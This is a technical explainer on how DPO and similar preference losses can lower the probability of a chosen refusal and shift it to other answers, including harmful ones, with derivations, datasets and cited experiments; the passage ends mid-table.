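# How pairwise preference losses behave when the preferred answer is a refusal

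## Pairwise preference losses and refusals as training targets

Developers teach a language model to decline requests mostly in the last stages of training, when the model can already predict text and they train it further on examples of good answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is often a refusal. Many of these examples pair two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A pairwise preference loss is a number that falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known loss of this kind.

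Because the loss depends on the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, it can fall even while the better answer becomes less probable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. This may do no harm if the better answer was one good summary among many, but if it was a refusal, a lot depends on which answers became more probable instead. It is not obvious how much of this is specific to refusals.

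### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

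$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$ that training adjusts.

If the five words and full stop of the refusal "I can't help with that." are one token each, with probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.11. A 300-token answer with a probability of 0.8 at every token has a probability of about $10^{-29}$. Short stock sentences can therefore account for a noticeable share of a model's total probability, while any particular long answer accounts for almost none, even when each of its tokens is very likely.

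Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimizes this quantity directly. The trainer supplies a prompt $x$ and one answer $y$, with no rejected answer. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so training raises the probability of the given answer token by token. Preference training usually follows SFT and starts from the resulting model.

### The DPO loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to shorten an older two-stage procedure. Trainers first fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to human preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The first stage uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for prompt $x$ as $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $r$ is the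 reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The derivation rests on a fact about the best possible model under that penalty. Its probabilities determine the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally the model as SFT left it. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty for drifting is. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term, too expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one answer from the reward of another to the same prompt and it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the training set:

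$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta M)\big]$$

$$M = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The chosen answer is $y^+$ and the rejected answer is $y^-$. The margin $M$ is the log-probability of $y^+$ minus that of $y^-$, each measured relative to the reference model. When the model starts as a copy of the reference, $M$ is initially 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

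For a given pair, the loss depends on the model only through the margin $M$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 and lowers the rejected answer's by 6, the margin is 10 and the loss is 0.31. The margin and loss are the same if training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 and the rejected answer's by 14. The chosen answer becomes about 55 times as probable in the first case and about 1/55 as probable in the second.

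In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) write a family of losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, as functions of the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The reference model only adds a fixed offset for each pair, so it does not keep the chosen answer's log-probability at any particular level.

### Where the pairs come from

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt and human raters pick the better one. Such pairs are on-policy because the model in training wrote both answers. Pairs from any other source are off-policy. Some authors, including Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, reserve "on-policy" for answers that trainers sample afresh during training, because the model's answers change somewhat as it trains.

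Public datasets are off-policy for almost everyone who uses them. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace where the answers in several of them came from. The harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF came mainly from one model with 52 billion parameters, and BeaverTails from one with 7 billion. UltraFeedback drew on 17 models. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs has no rating step, and GPT-4's answer is always chosen over one from the smaller LLaMA-13B.

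An answer's starting probability depends on its source. A model's own samples usually have a high probability under the model, while another author's answer may start at a very low log-probability. Neither source is always better for general quality. In one round of DPO, Sun and colleagues found that on-policy pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for off-policy pairs. For Zephyr, on-policy pairs raised it by 5.6 points and off-policy pairs by 12.7.

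### What a refusal looks like as a training target

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, whether because the request is harmful or because the model lacks the knowledge. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds and cites work that used DPO to make models answer the questions they can and decline the rest. Compliance is an answer that does what the user requested. Whether an answer counts as refusal or compliance depends on its content, not its opening words. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of 440 unsafe requests spread evenly over 44 categories, counts an answer as compliance if it opens with "I'm sorry" and then supplies the instructions, and as a refusal if it opens with "Sure" and supplies nothing useful.

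Most refusals are nevertheless easy to recognise from their first words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Even the first token can be enough to identify a refusal: *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B was asked about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, "I" opened the large majority of its refusals and almost none of its compliant answers, which mostly began with "The" or "To".

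Refusals are also much alike from one prompt to the next, whereas a good answer about tax law shares little with a good answer about bread. In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals of harmless questions were the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The safety training set in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) answers every harmful request with a line drawn at random from 20 templates, so the target doesn't depend on what the user asked.

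Shortness is the least dependable of these features. Qi and colleagues print the start of a 325-token Llama-2 refusal, and Röttger and colleagues found that the other models' refusals were often long and varied. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split a refusal into a short, formulaic statement that declines the request and a rationale that explains why. Most refusals in the safety dataset they examined begin with the statement and then give the rationale, which can be as long and specific as any other answer.

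In newer models, the first words of an answer are also a less reliable sign of whether it is a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a detector that looks only at opening phrases with a judgement of the whole answer. The detector gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with a judged rate of 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with a judged 11.5%, because that model declines in a conversational tone. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, whether they refuse can be decided during the reasoning, before the visible answer begins.

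### Four kinds of pair

"Training on refusals with DPO" can mean quite different things, depending on what sits on each side of the pair.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over harmful compliance | harmful | declines | gives the harmful content |
| Refusal over refusal | harmful | declines | declines in other words |
| Compliance over compliance | harmful | gives harmful content | gives other harmful content |
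| Helpful answer over refusal | harmless | does what the user asked | declines |

In the standard preference pair for refusal training, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies with a harmful request. A model that already refuses will not readily write the rejected answer, so Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers until it complied, then used the copy to write more of them. When the reason to refuse is missing knowledge, the preferred answer is "I don't know" and the rejected answer is an invented one.

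Preference pairs in which both answers are refusals mostly arise from on-policy sampling rather than by design. If a model refuses a harmful prompt 80% of the time, two independent answers will be two refusals in 64% of cases, a refusal and a compliant answer in 32%, and two compliant answers in 4%. Refusal rates vary across real prompts, and many prompts draw a refusal nearly every time, which leaves even fewer mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from chat models that were already moderately safe, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. They used a general-purpose reward model to break ties between two refusals or two compliant answers, which does not guarantee that the chosen answer is the less harmful one.

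Trainers sometimes reverse the usual safety pair, so that a helpful answer is preferred over a refusal. They use these pairs to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests.

### One refusal sentence and refusing in any words

A training pair contains one particular refusal, but developers care about the probability that the model refuses at all, which is the sum of the probabilities of every answer that declines. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the general problem using multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability although they mean the same thing, so the probability of either string understates the probability the model assigns to their shared meaning. The same problem applies to refusals, which can be worded in a great many ways.

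This example uses invented numbers to show how much the two quantities can differ. A model trains on one harmful prompt, with one refusal sentence as the chosen answer and one harmful text as the rejected answer. Runs A and B are two possible outcomes of the training.

| | Before | After, run A | After, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen refusal sentence | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All other refusals | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.200 |
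| The rejected harmful answer | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| All other harmful answers | 0.230 | 0.099 | 0.649 |
| Anything else | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total probability of refusing | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.300 |

In both runs the chosen sentence loses three quarters of its probability and the rejected answer loses more, so the margin rises from 0 to about 1.6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.62. A trainer who watches only the loss and the log-probabilities of the pair cannot tell that run A has made the model safer and run B has made it much more dangerous.

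Measuring the total takes some care. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list $\mathcal{S}$ of refusal phrases:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The sum misses every refusal that is not on the list, and a short entry such as "No," can also open an answer that complies. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses a similar sum and notes that it favours short phrases, because each added token lowers a phrase's probability. Tracking a single opening takes less compute. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tracks the log-probability of "I can't", which covers about 88% of the refusals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All these measures would be misleading if training moved the model from listed refusals to unlisted ones, as could easily happen in run A. It is safer to sample full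 answers and have a person or another model judge them.

Benchmarks take that second route, at least in part. SORRY-Bench measures refusal of harmful requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 safe prompts that models are prone to refuse, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that accept everything. XSTest has become easy, since the models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of it. A commercial product's refusal rate can also combine the model's own refusals with prompts blocked by the provider's filter. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused only another 6.2%, which is the most that preference training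 can account for.

### Three tests of whether an effect is special to refusals

"Special to refusals" can mean at least three things, and an effect may pass one test and fail another.

One way to test whether refusals cause the chosen answer to become less probable is to look at DPO on other kinds of answers, such as summaries or answers to mathematics problems. If the chosen answer's probability also falls there, then refusing is not what causes the drop.

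An effect that occurs with any kind of preferred answer may still be larger when that answer is a refusal. A fair comparison is hard because refusals differ from ordinary answers in several ways at once. If a fixed six-word greeting, repeated across thousands of prompts, behaved just as a stock refusal does, the cause would be brevity and repetition, and a trainer could remove the extra effect by writing longer and more varied refusals.

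The last is consequence, because the same shift in probability can matter more depending on which answers gain it. When a summary loses probability, the gain usually goes to another summary, perhaps a slightly worse one. On a harmful prompt, the main alternative to refusing is complying, so a shift of ordinary size can turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. This calls for extra care with refusals even if the mathematics is the same for every chosen answer.

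## Why the chosen answer can lose probability

In real training runs, as in the invented example, the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, was trained with DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from -247.2 to -308.3. The average for the rejected answers fell almost three times as far, from -258.9 to -436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability during training is called a chosen-probability decline. Once it starts, it tends to continue. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it in each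 of the next three.

The chosen answer can lose probability because the same parameters produce both answers. A change that makes the rejected answer less probable usually affects the chosen answer too, and the loss does not penalise a drop in the chosen answer's probability as long as the gap between the two widens.

### One training step

The score vector of an answer is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Each pair has two of them:

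$$s_+ = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x), \qquad s_- = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

Training moves the parameters along the negative gradient of the loss. If the loss depends on the model only through the two log-probabilities, the chain rule gives

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = d_+ s_+ - d_- s_-$$

where $d_+$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and $d_-$ is the rate at which it rises with the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, use this split to compare many losses. The score vectors depend on the model and the pair, while the choice of loss affects only the two weights.

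With step size $\eta$, one step changes the parameters by $\eta(d_+ s_+ - d_- s_-)$. For a small step, the change in an answer's log-probability is approximately the dot product of its score vector with that step:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[d_+\|s_+\|^2 - d_-\,(s_+ \cdot s_-)\big]$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big[d_+\,(s_+ \cdot s_-) - d_-\|s_-\|^2\big]$$

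The term $d_+\|s_+\|^2$ always raises the chosen answer's probability. The term $d_-(s_+ \cdot s_-)$ is a side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability. If the two score vectors point in similar directions, a step away from $s_-$ is also partly a step away from $s_+$.

In DPO both weights equal $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$, a form that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also derives. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight starts at 0.05, when the margin $M$ is zero, and shrinks as the margin grows. Because it is positive and the same for both answers, it affects how fast they move but not in which direction. The chosen answer therefore loses probability whenever

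$$s_+ \cdot s_- > \|s_+\|^2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \rho\,\|s_-\| > \|s_+\|$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the score vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the chosen answer's score vector has length 2 and the rejected answer's has length 5. The table gives the changes after one DPO step, in units of $\eta$ times the common weight.

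| Cosine | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -1 | -20 | +19 |
| 0.4 | 0 | -21 | +21 |
| 0.2 | +2 | -23 | +25 |
| 0 | +4 | -25 | +29 |

At a cosine of 0.5 the dot product is $0.5 \times 2 \times 5 = 5$, so the chosen answer moves by $4 - 5 = -1$ and the rejected one by $5 - 25 = -20$. The chosen answer rises only if the cosine is below 0.4. The margin grows in every row because its change under DPO is proportional to $\|s_+ - s_-\|^2$, which is never negative.

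### Three ways for the margin to grow

The margin can grow when both answers lose probability, if the rejected one loses more, as in the top row. It can also grow when the chosen answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it, as most trainers would expect, or when both gain and the chosen one gains more. For example, swapping the two lengths in the example, at a cosine of 0.5, gives a rise of 20 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one. In refusal training, the harmful answer would then become more probable while the loss fell.

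Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) worked out these cases and their conditions in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The cases arise because the change in each answer's probability depends on the other answer's gradient, which they called gradient entanglement. In their main experiments, which used Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on summaries of online posts, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected summaries. They also observed that the rejected answer's score vector was often longer than the chosen answer's, which makes the chosen answer more likely to lose probability.

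The 2026 analysis by Chen and colleagues covers more losses, including some that have a separate term for each answer instead of a shared margin. When the cosine is positive, as it typically was in their runs, the outcome depends on the ratio $d_+/d_-$. We define $k$ as the length of the rejected answer's score vector divided by the length of the chosen answer's.

| Ratio of chosen to rejected weight | In the example ($k = 2.5$, $\rho = 0.5$) | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
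|---|---|---|---|
| Below $\rho k$ | Below 1.25 | falls | falls |
| Between $\rho k$ and $k/\rho$ | 1.25 to 5 | rises | falls |
| Above $k/\rho$ | Above 5 | rises | rises |

DPO's ratio is always 1, which is too low in this example. The middle range is wide when the cosine between the score vectors is low, and it shrinks to a single point as the cosine approaches 1. So when the model treats two answers as almost the same, hardly any choice of weights will raise one and lower the other.

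### How different losses set the weights

Several alternatives to DPO differ from it in these weights. In the table below, $m$ is the margin without a reference model, and $\bar m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the answers' average log-probabilities per token. The chosen and rejected answers have $n_+$ and $n_-$ tokens, and their log-probabilities relative to the reference model are $z_+$ and $z_-$. The hyperparameters are $\tau$, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$, and $\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$.

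| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$ | 1 |
| IPO | $2(\tau - M)$ | $2(\tau - M)$ | 1 |
| SimPO | $(\beta/n_+)\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar m)$ | $(\beta/n_-)\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar m)$ | $n_-/n_+$ |
| CPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | above 1 |
| KTO | $\lambda_+\,\sigma'(-z_+)$ | $\lambda_-\,\sigma'(z_-)$ | varies |

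IPO (identity preference optimization) targets a fixed margin $\tau$ rather than an ever larger one. Until the margin reaches $\tau$, the chosen answer can lose probability under the same condition as in DPO. Beyond $\tau$, both weights become negative, so the gradient step reverses direction.

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) adds a supervised term that directly raises the chosen answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 1 (the value Yuan and colleagues used), the chosen weight starts at 1.05 and the rejected weight at 0.05 if $m$ is zero. That ratio of 21 prevents the chosen answer from declining in the example above, but it is far above the middle range. In units of $\eta$ times the rejected weight, the chosen answer would rise by 79 and the rejected one by 80, so the margin would shrink slightly. Protecting the chosen answer this way can weaken the push against the rejected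 one.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) does not need pairs, since it compares each answer separately with the reference model. The table gives the weights for a simplified version that Chen and colleagues analyse. If $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are equal, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight starts at 1 and is about 11 once the chosen answer has lost 1 unit of log-probability and the rejected one 4. Yuan and colleagues concluded that no general prediction is possible for KTO, because trainers tune $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ for each task.

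SimPO (simple preference optimization) divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which matters most when the refusal is short. If the chosen answer is a 20-token refusal and the rejected answer is a 300-token compliance, their log-probabilities get weights proportional to 1/20 and 1/300, so the refusal's weight is 15 times larger. DPO would weight them equally. This comparison is inferred from the formula, not measured on refusals.

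Whether 15 is a good ratio depends on how an answer's score vector, which is the sum of one gradient per token, grows with the number of tokens. Suppose the token gradients are all about the same size. If they also point the same way, the compliance's score vector is 15 times as long as the refusal's. A ratio of 15 is then in the centre of the middle range, whereas DPO would lower the refusal's probability at any cosine above about 0.07. If the token gradients are instead perpendicular to one another, the score vector's length grows only with the square root of the number of tokens, so the compliance's is about 3.9 times as long as the refusal's. At any cosine above about 0.26, DPO would then lower the probability of both answers and SimPO would raise both, including the harmful one.

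Chen and colleagues tested the losses on general preference data. On Pythia-410M, DPO and IPO repeatedly fell below the middle range, and both answers lost probability. CPO often reached or passed the upper edge, and both answers gained probability. SimPO mostly stayed closer to the range on that model, but on the larger Pythia-2.8B it also lowered the probability of both answers for long stretches. DDRO, which has separate terms for the two answers, also left the range on Pythia-2.8B, so separating the terms does not guarantee that a loss stays within it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the decline under DPO was milder and gradual.

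### Why the two score vectors overlap

A good answer and a bad one can have similar score vectors. Yuan and colleagues traced much of this similarity to words the answers share. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short posts, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer, and varied only the wording around the label.

The chosen answer gained probability when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine was negative for the single words, positive with the short shared ending, and higher with the long one.

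For single-token answers there is a short proof, under the simplifying assumptions that only the model's last layer is trainable and that it considers $N$ tokens equally likely. If $h$ is the model's internal state at that position, then

$$s_+ \cdot s_- = -\frac{1}{N}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|s_+\|^2 = \|s_-\|^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\|h\|^2$$

The dot product is negative, so raising one token helps to lower the other.

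Words that both answers share before they first differ have the same context in each, so under DPO their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. This isn't generally true of shared words after that point. Suppose the preferred answer contains "Positive sentiment" where the rejected one contains "Negative sentiment". The loss raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the model represents these two contexts in much the same way. If the word has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative", the upward push on its output score is proportional to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the downward push to $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. The downward push is larger, so to the extent that the model represents the contexts alike, the word becomes less probable in both answers.

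Shared words are only one source of overlap. The next section describes the CHES score, which measures how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers.

### Training with only half of DPO

The push against the rejected answer causes the decline, but removing it can make the model's answers worse. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated DPO's gradient into a positive half, $d_+ s_+$, and a negative half, $-d_- s_-$, and trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback. When they dropped the negative half from the start, the models had lower win rates on AlpacaEval during the early phase of training. Win rates were also lower when they took models partway through ordinary DPO and continued with the negative half alone.

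The ablations removed each half at times chosen by measuring whether that half moved the model towards the answers the fully trained model would eventually give. On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training data, most of the movement towards those answers came from the positive half. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive half moved the model towards the final answers early in training and the negative half moved it away from them, but this later reversed. The results suggest that each half is useful even while it moves the model away from the final answers, perhaps because it limits the other's effect.

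Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted the weight from the positive half to the negative half during training. Several such schedules gave Qwen3-1.7B win rates between 83.6% and 87.9%, compared with 72.1% for standard DPO. The schedule they selected for this model ends with only the negative half. By the equations above, a step with $d_+ = 0$ lowers the chosen answer's probability whenever the cosine is positive. A model can apparently become more helpful in general even when the weights favour lowering that probability. These experiments did not measure refusal of harmful requests, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

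### What a first-order analysis leaves out

The equations describe one small step on one pair. Real steps have a finite size, and the approximation ignores the way gradients change along the step. Wang and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error for the loss on a fixed set of answers. If $g$ is the gradient that the step follows and $H$ limits how fast the gradient of that loss can change, the error is at most

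$$\frac{H\eta^2}{2}\|g\|^2$$

Halving the step size therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Predictions close to zero remain unreliable because a small error can reverse their sign. In the same study, the first-order estimates almost perfectly matched the actual effects of single DPO steps on Qwen3-1.7B.

The gradient condition is a less reliable predictor over a whole training run. Yuan and colleagues found in their sentiment experiments that the chosen answers with shared endings lost probability even though the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a decline. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose there. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the experiment was meant to illustrate the mechanism.

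The score vectors change at every step, so a pair can move in and out of the middle range. In one Mistral-7B run, Chen and colleagues saw brief periods in which both answers lost probability despite using reward calibration, which adjusts the weights to stay within the range. The actual step can also point in a different direction from $d_+ s_+ - d_- s_-$, because most trainers use the AdamW optimizer, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones, rescales it separately for each parameter and shrinks the parameters slightly.

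Trainers also use many pairs at once. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which one step on an isolated pair raised the chosen answer's probability and lowered the rejected answer's. With many pairs, the gradient from one pair also affected similar answers in others, which the paper gives as a possible cause of the decline. A later section covers such effects between prompts. The condition is better suited to explaining how a decline can arise and what makes one more likely than to predicting the result of a particular run.

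### What changes when the chosen answer is a refusal

The derivation does not depend on what the chosen answer says. The decline also appears with summaries, sentiment labels and general assistant answers, so it is not specific to refusals. *Suan* (2026), which studies safety training, likewise attributes the decline to the difference between the two gradients and not to anything about declining a request. Refusals can still change the terms of the condition, and some of their usual features make the decline more likely while others make it less likely.

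A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so $\|s_+\|$ for a short refusal tends to be small relative to $\|s_-\|$ for a long compliant answer. Under DPO, this makes the refusal's probability more likely to fall.

Predictability has a similar effect. *GAW-PO* (2026) shows that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 1, and one at 0.99 contributes 0.02. For the six-token refusal in the previous section, these sizes add up to 3.5. If SFT had already raised every token to 0.99, the total would be 0.12. The parameter gradient also depends on the rest of the network, but a stock refusal that the model already gives readily will probably have a short score vector. As the refusal's tokens lose probability, they contribute more again,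 which partly limits the decline. But the rejected answer's tokens also contribute more as training suppresses them, so the balance between the two answers need not improve.

Low overlap with the rejected answer can help a refusal. "I can't help with that" shares few words with instructions for making a weapon, so the cosine between them is probably low. When both answers are refusals, they often share most of their wording, and the cosine may be high. If they begin with the same words, DPO's gradient does not directly raise or lower the probability of those words.

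The condition for a single pair does not include the effect of repeating an answer across pairs. If the same refusal sentence is the chosen answer to thousands of harmful prompts, training on the other pairs may raise its probability enough to offset a decline from any one pair. If the dataset also contains harmless prompts with that sentence as the rejected answer, training on those pairs pushes its probability down.

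A refusal with a long explanation specific to the request has more tokens than a stock refusal, and they are less predictable. Its score vector is therefore probably longer, which makes its probability less likely to fall under DPO, unless the explanation repeats so much of the harmful answer's vocabulary that the cosine between the two answers' score vectors also rises.

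## Which answers gain the lost probability

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when both answers in a training pair become less probable, other answers must become more probable. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" when the loss falls but the chosen answers lose log-probability on average, and probability shifts to answers outside the pairs. Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the invented example with two training runs, displacement was benign in run A and catastrophic in run B.

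Displacement is probably benign most of the time in general chat training, where DPO has a good record. It does more damage where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to the poorer mathematics and reasoning results that several groups have found after DPO. Unlike a mathematics problem, a harmful request has thousands of acceptable answers, because a model can decline it in many different words, and any of these refusals could safely gain the lost probability. But Razin and colleagues found that harmful answers can gain it instead.

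### Experiments with one-word answers

They began with a very small case, using prompts that quoted a statement about whether ends justify means and asking the model if it would say such a thing. After SFT on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one word chosen and another rejected. They repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over runs, and the words with a different meaning that gained probability.

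| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Gains by words of different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

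The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. When the chosen and rejected words were opposites, the lost probability went to variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. When the two words meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. In four of the six rows, the chosen word was more probable after 100 steps than before training. In the other two, most of the final gain went to harmless variants of the chosen word. The catastrophic shift to "Yes" in the OLMo-1B runs was brief. After 5 steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers and " no" had gained 0.90.

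The experiment is better evidence about causes. Other researchers had attributed the decline to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the SFT stage. But the decline occurred even in an 8-billion-parameter model, which has plenty of capacity to separate two words, when it was trained on a single prompt. Razin and colleagues also saw declines in models that had skipped SFT and in models trained with IPO. Without SFT, though, only Gemma-2B moved notable probability to words with a different meaning.

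### How the opposite word gains

The last step of a language model's computation explains much of this. The network turns the prompt into a hidden state, a list of numbers $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$ of the same length, and the dot product $W_z \cdot h$ is the token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities.

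Razin and colleagues analyse training as if the hidden state were itself a parameter that training could move freely. This simplification leaves out the rest of the network. For a single pair of one-token answers, the rate at which any other token $z$ gains log-probability is then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = w\,\big[W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) + c\big]$$

The weight $w$ comes from the loss and is positive, and $c$ is the same for every token outside the pair. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose output vectors point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected vector, even if those tokens don't resemble the chosen token.

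A two-dimensional example shows how this can favour the opposite word. Let the output vectors be (-1, 0.5) for No, (-2, 0.5) for Never and (1, 0.5) for Yes, where the first coordinate roughly measures how affirmative a word is. If No is chosen and Never rejected, the difference is (1, 0), so training moves the hidden state in the affirmative direction. This separates No from Never, because No is less negative, but Yes lies further in that direction than both.

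Training also moves the output vector for No towards the hidden state and the one for Never away from it. This raises the score of No by $\|h\|^2$ and lowers that of Never by the same amount. Suppose the hidden state is (0, 0.5), which gives all three words a probability of 1/3. The table shows the initial rates of change, in units of $w$.

| Word | Score, through the hidden state | Score, through the output vectors | Log-probability |
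|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0 | +1.67 |
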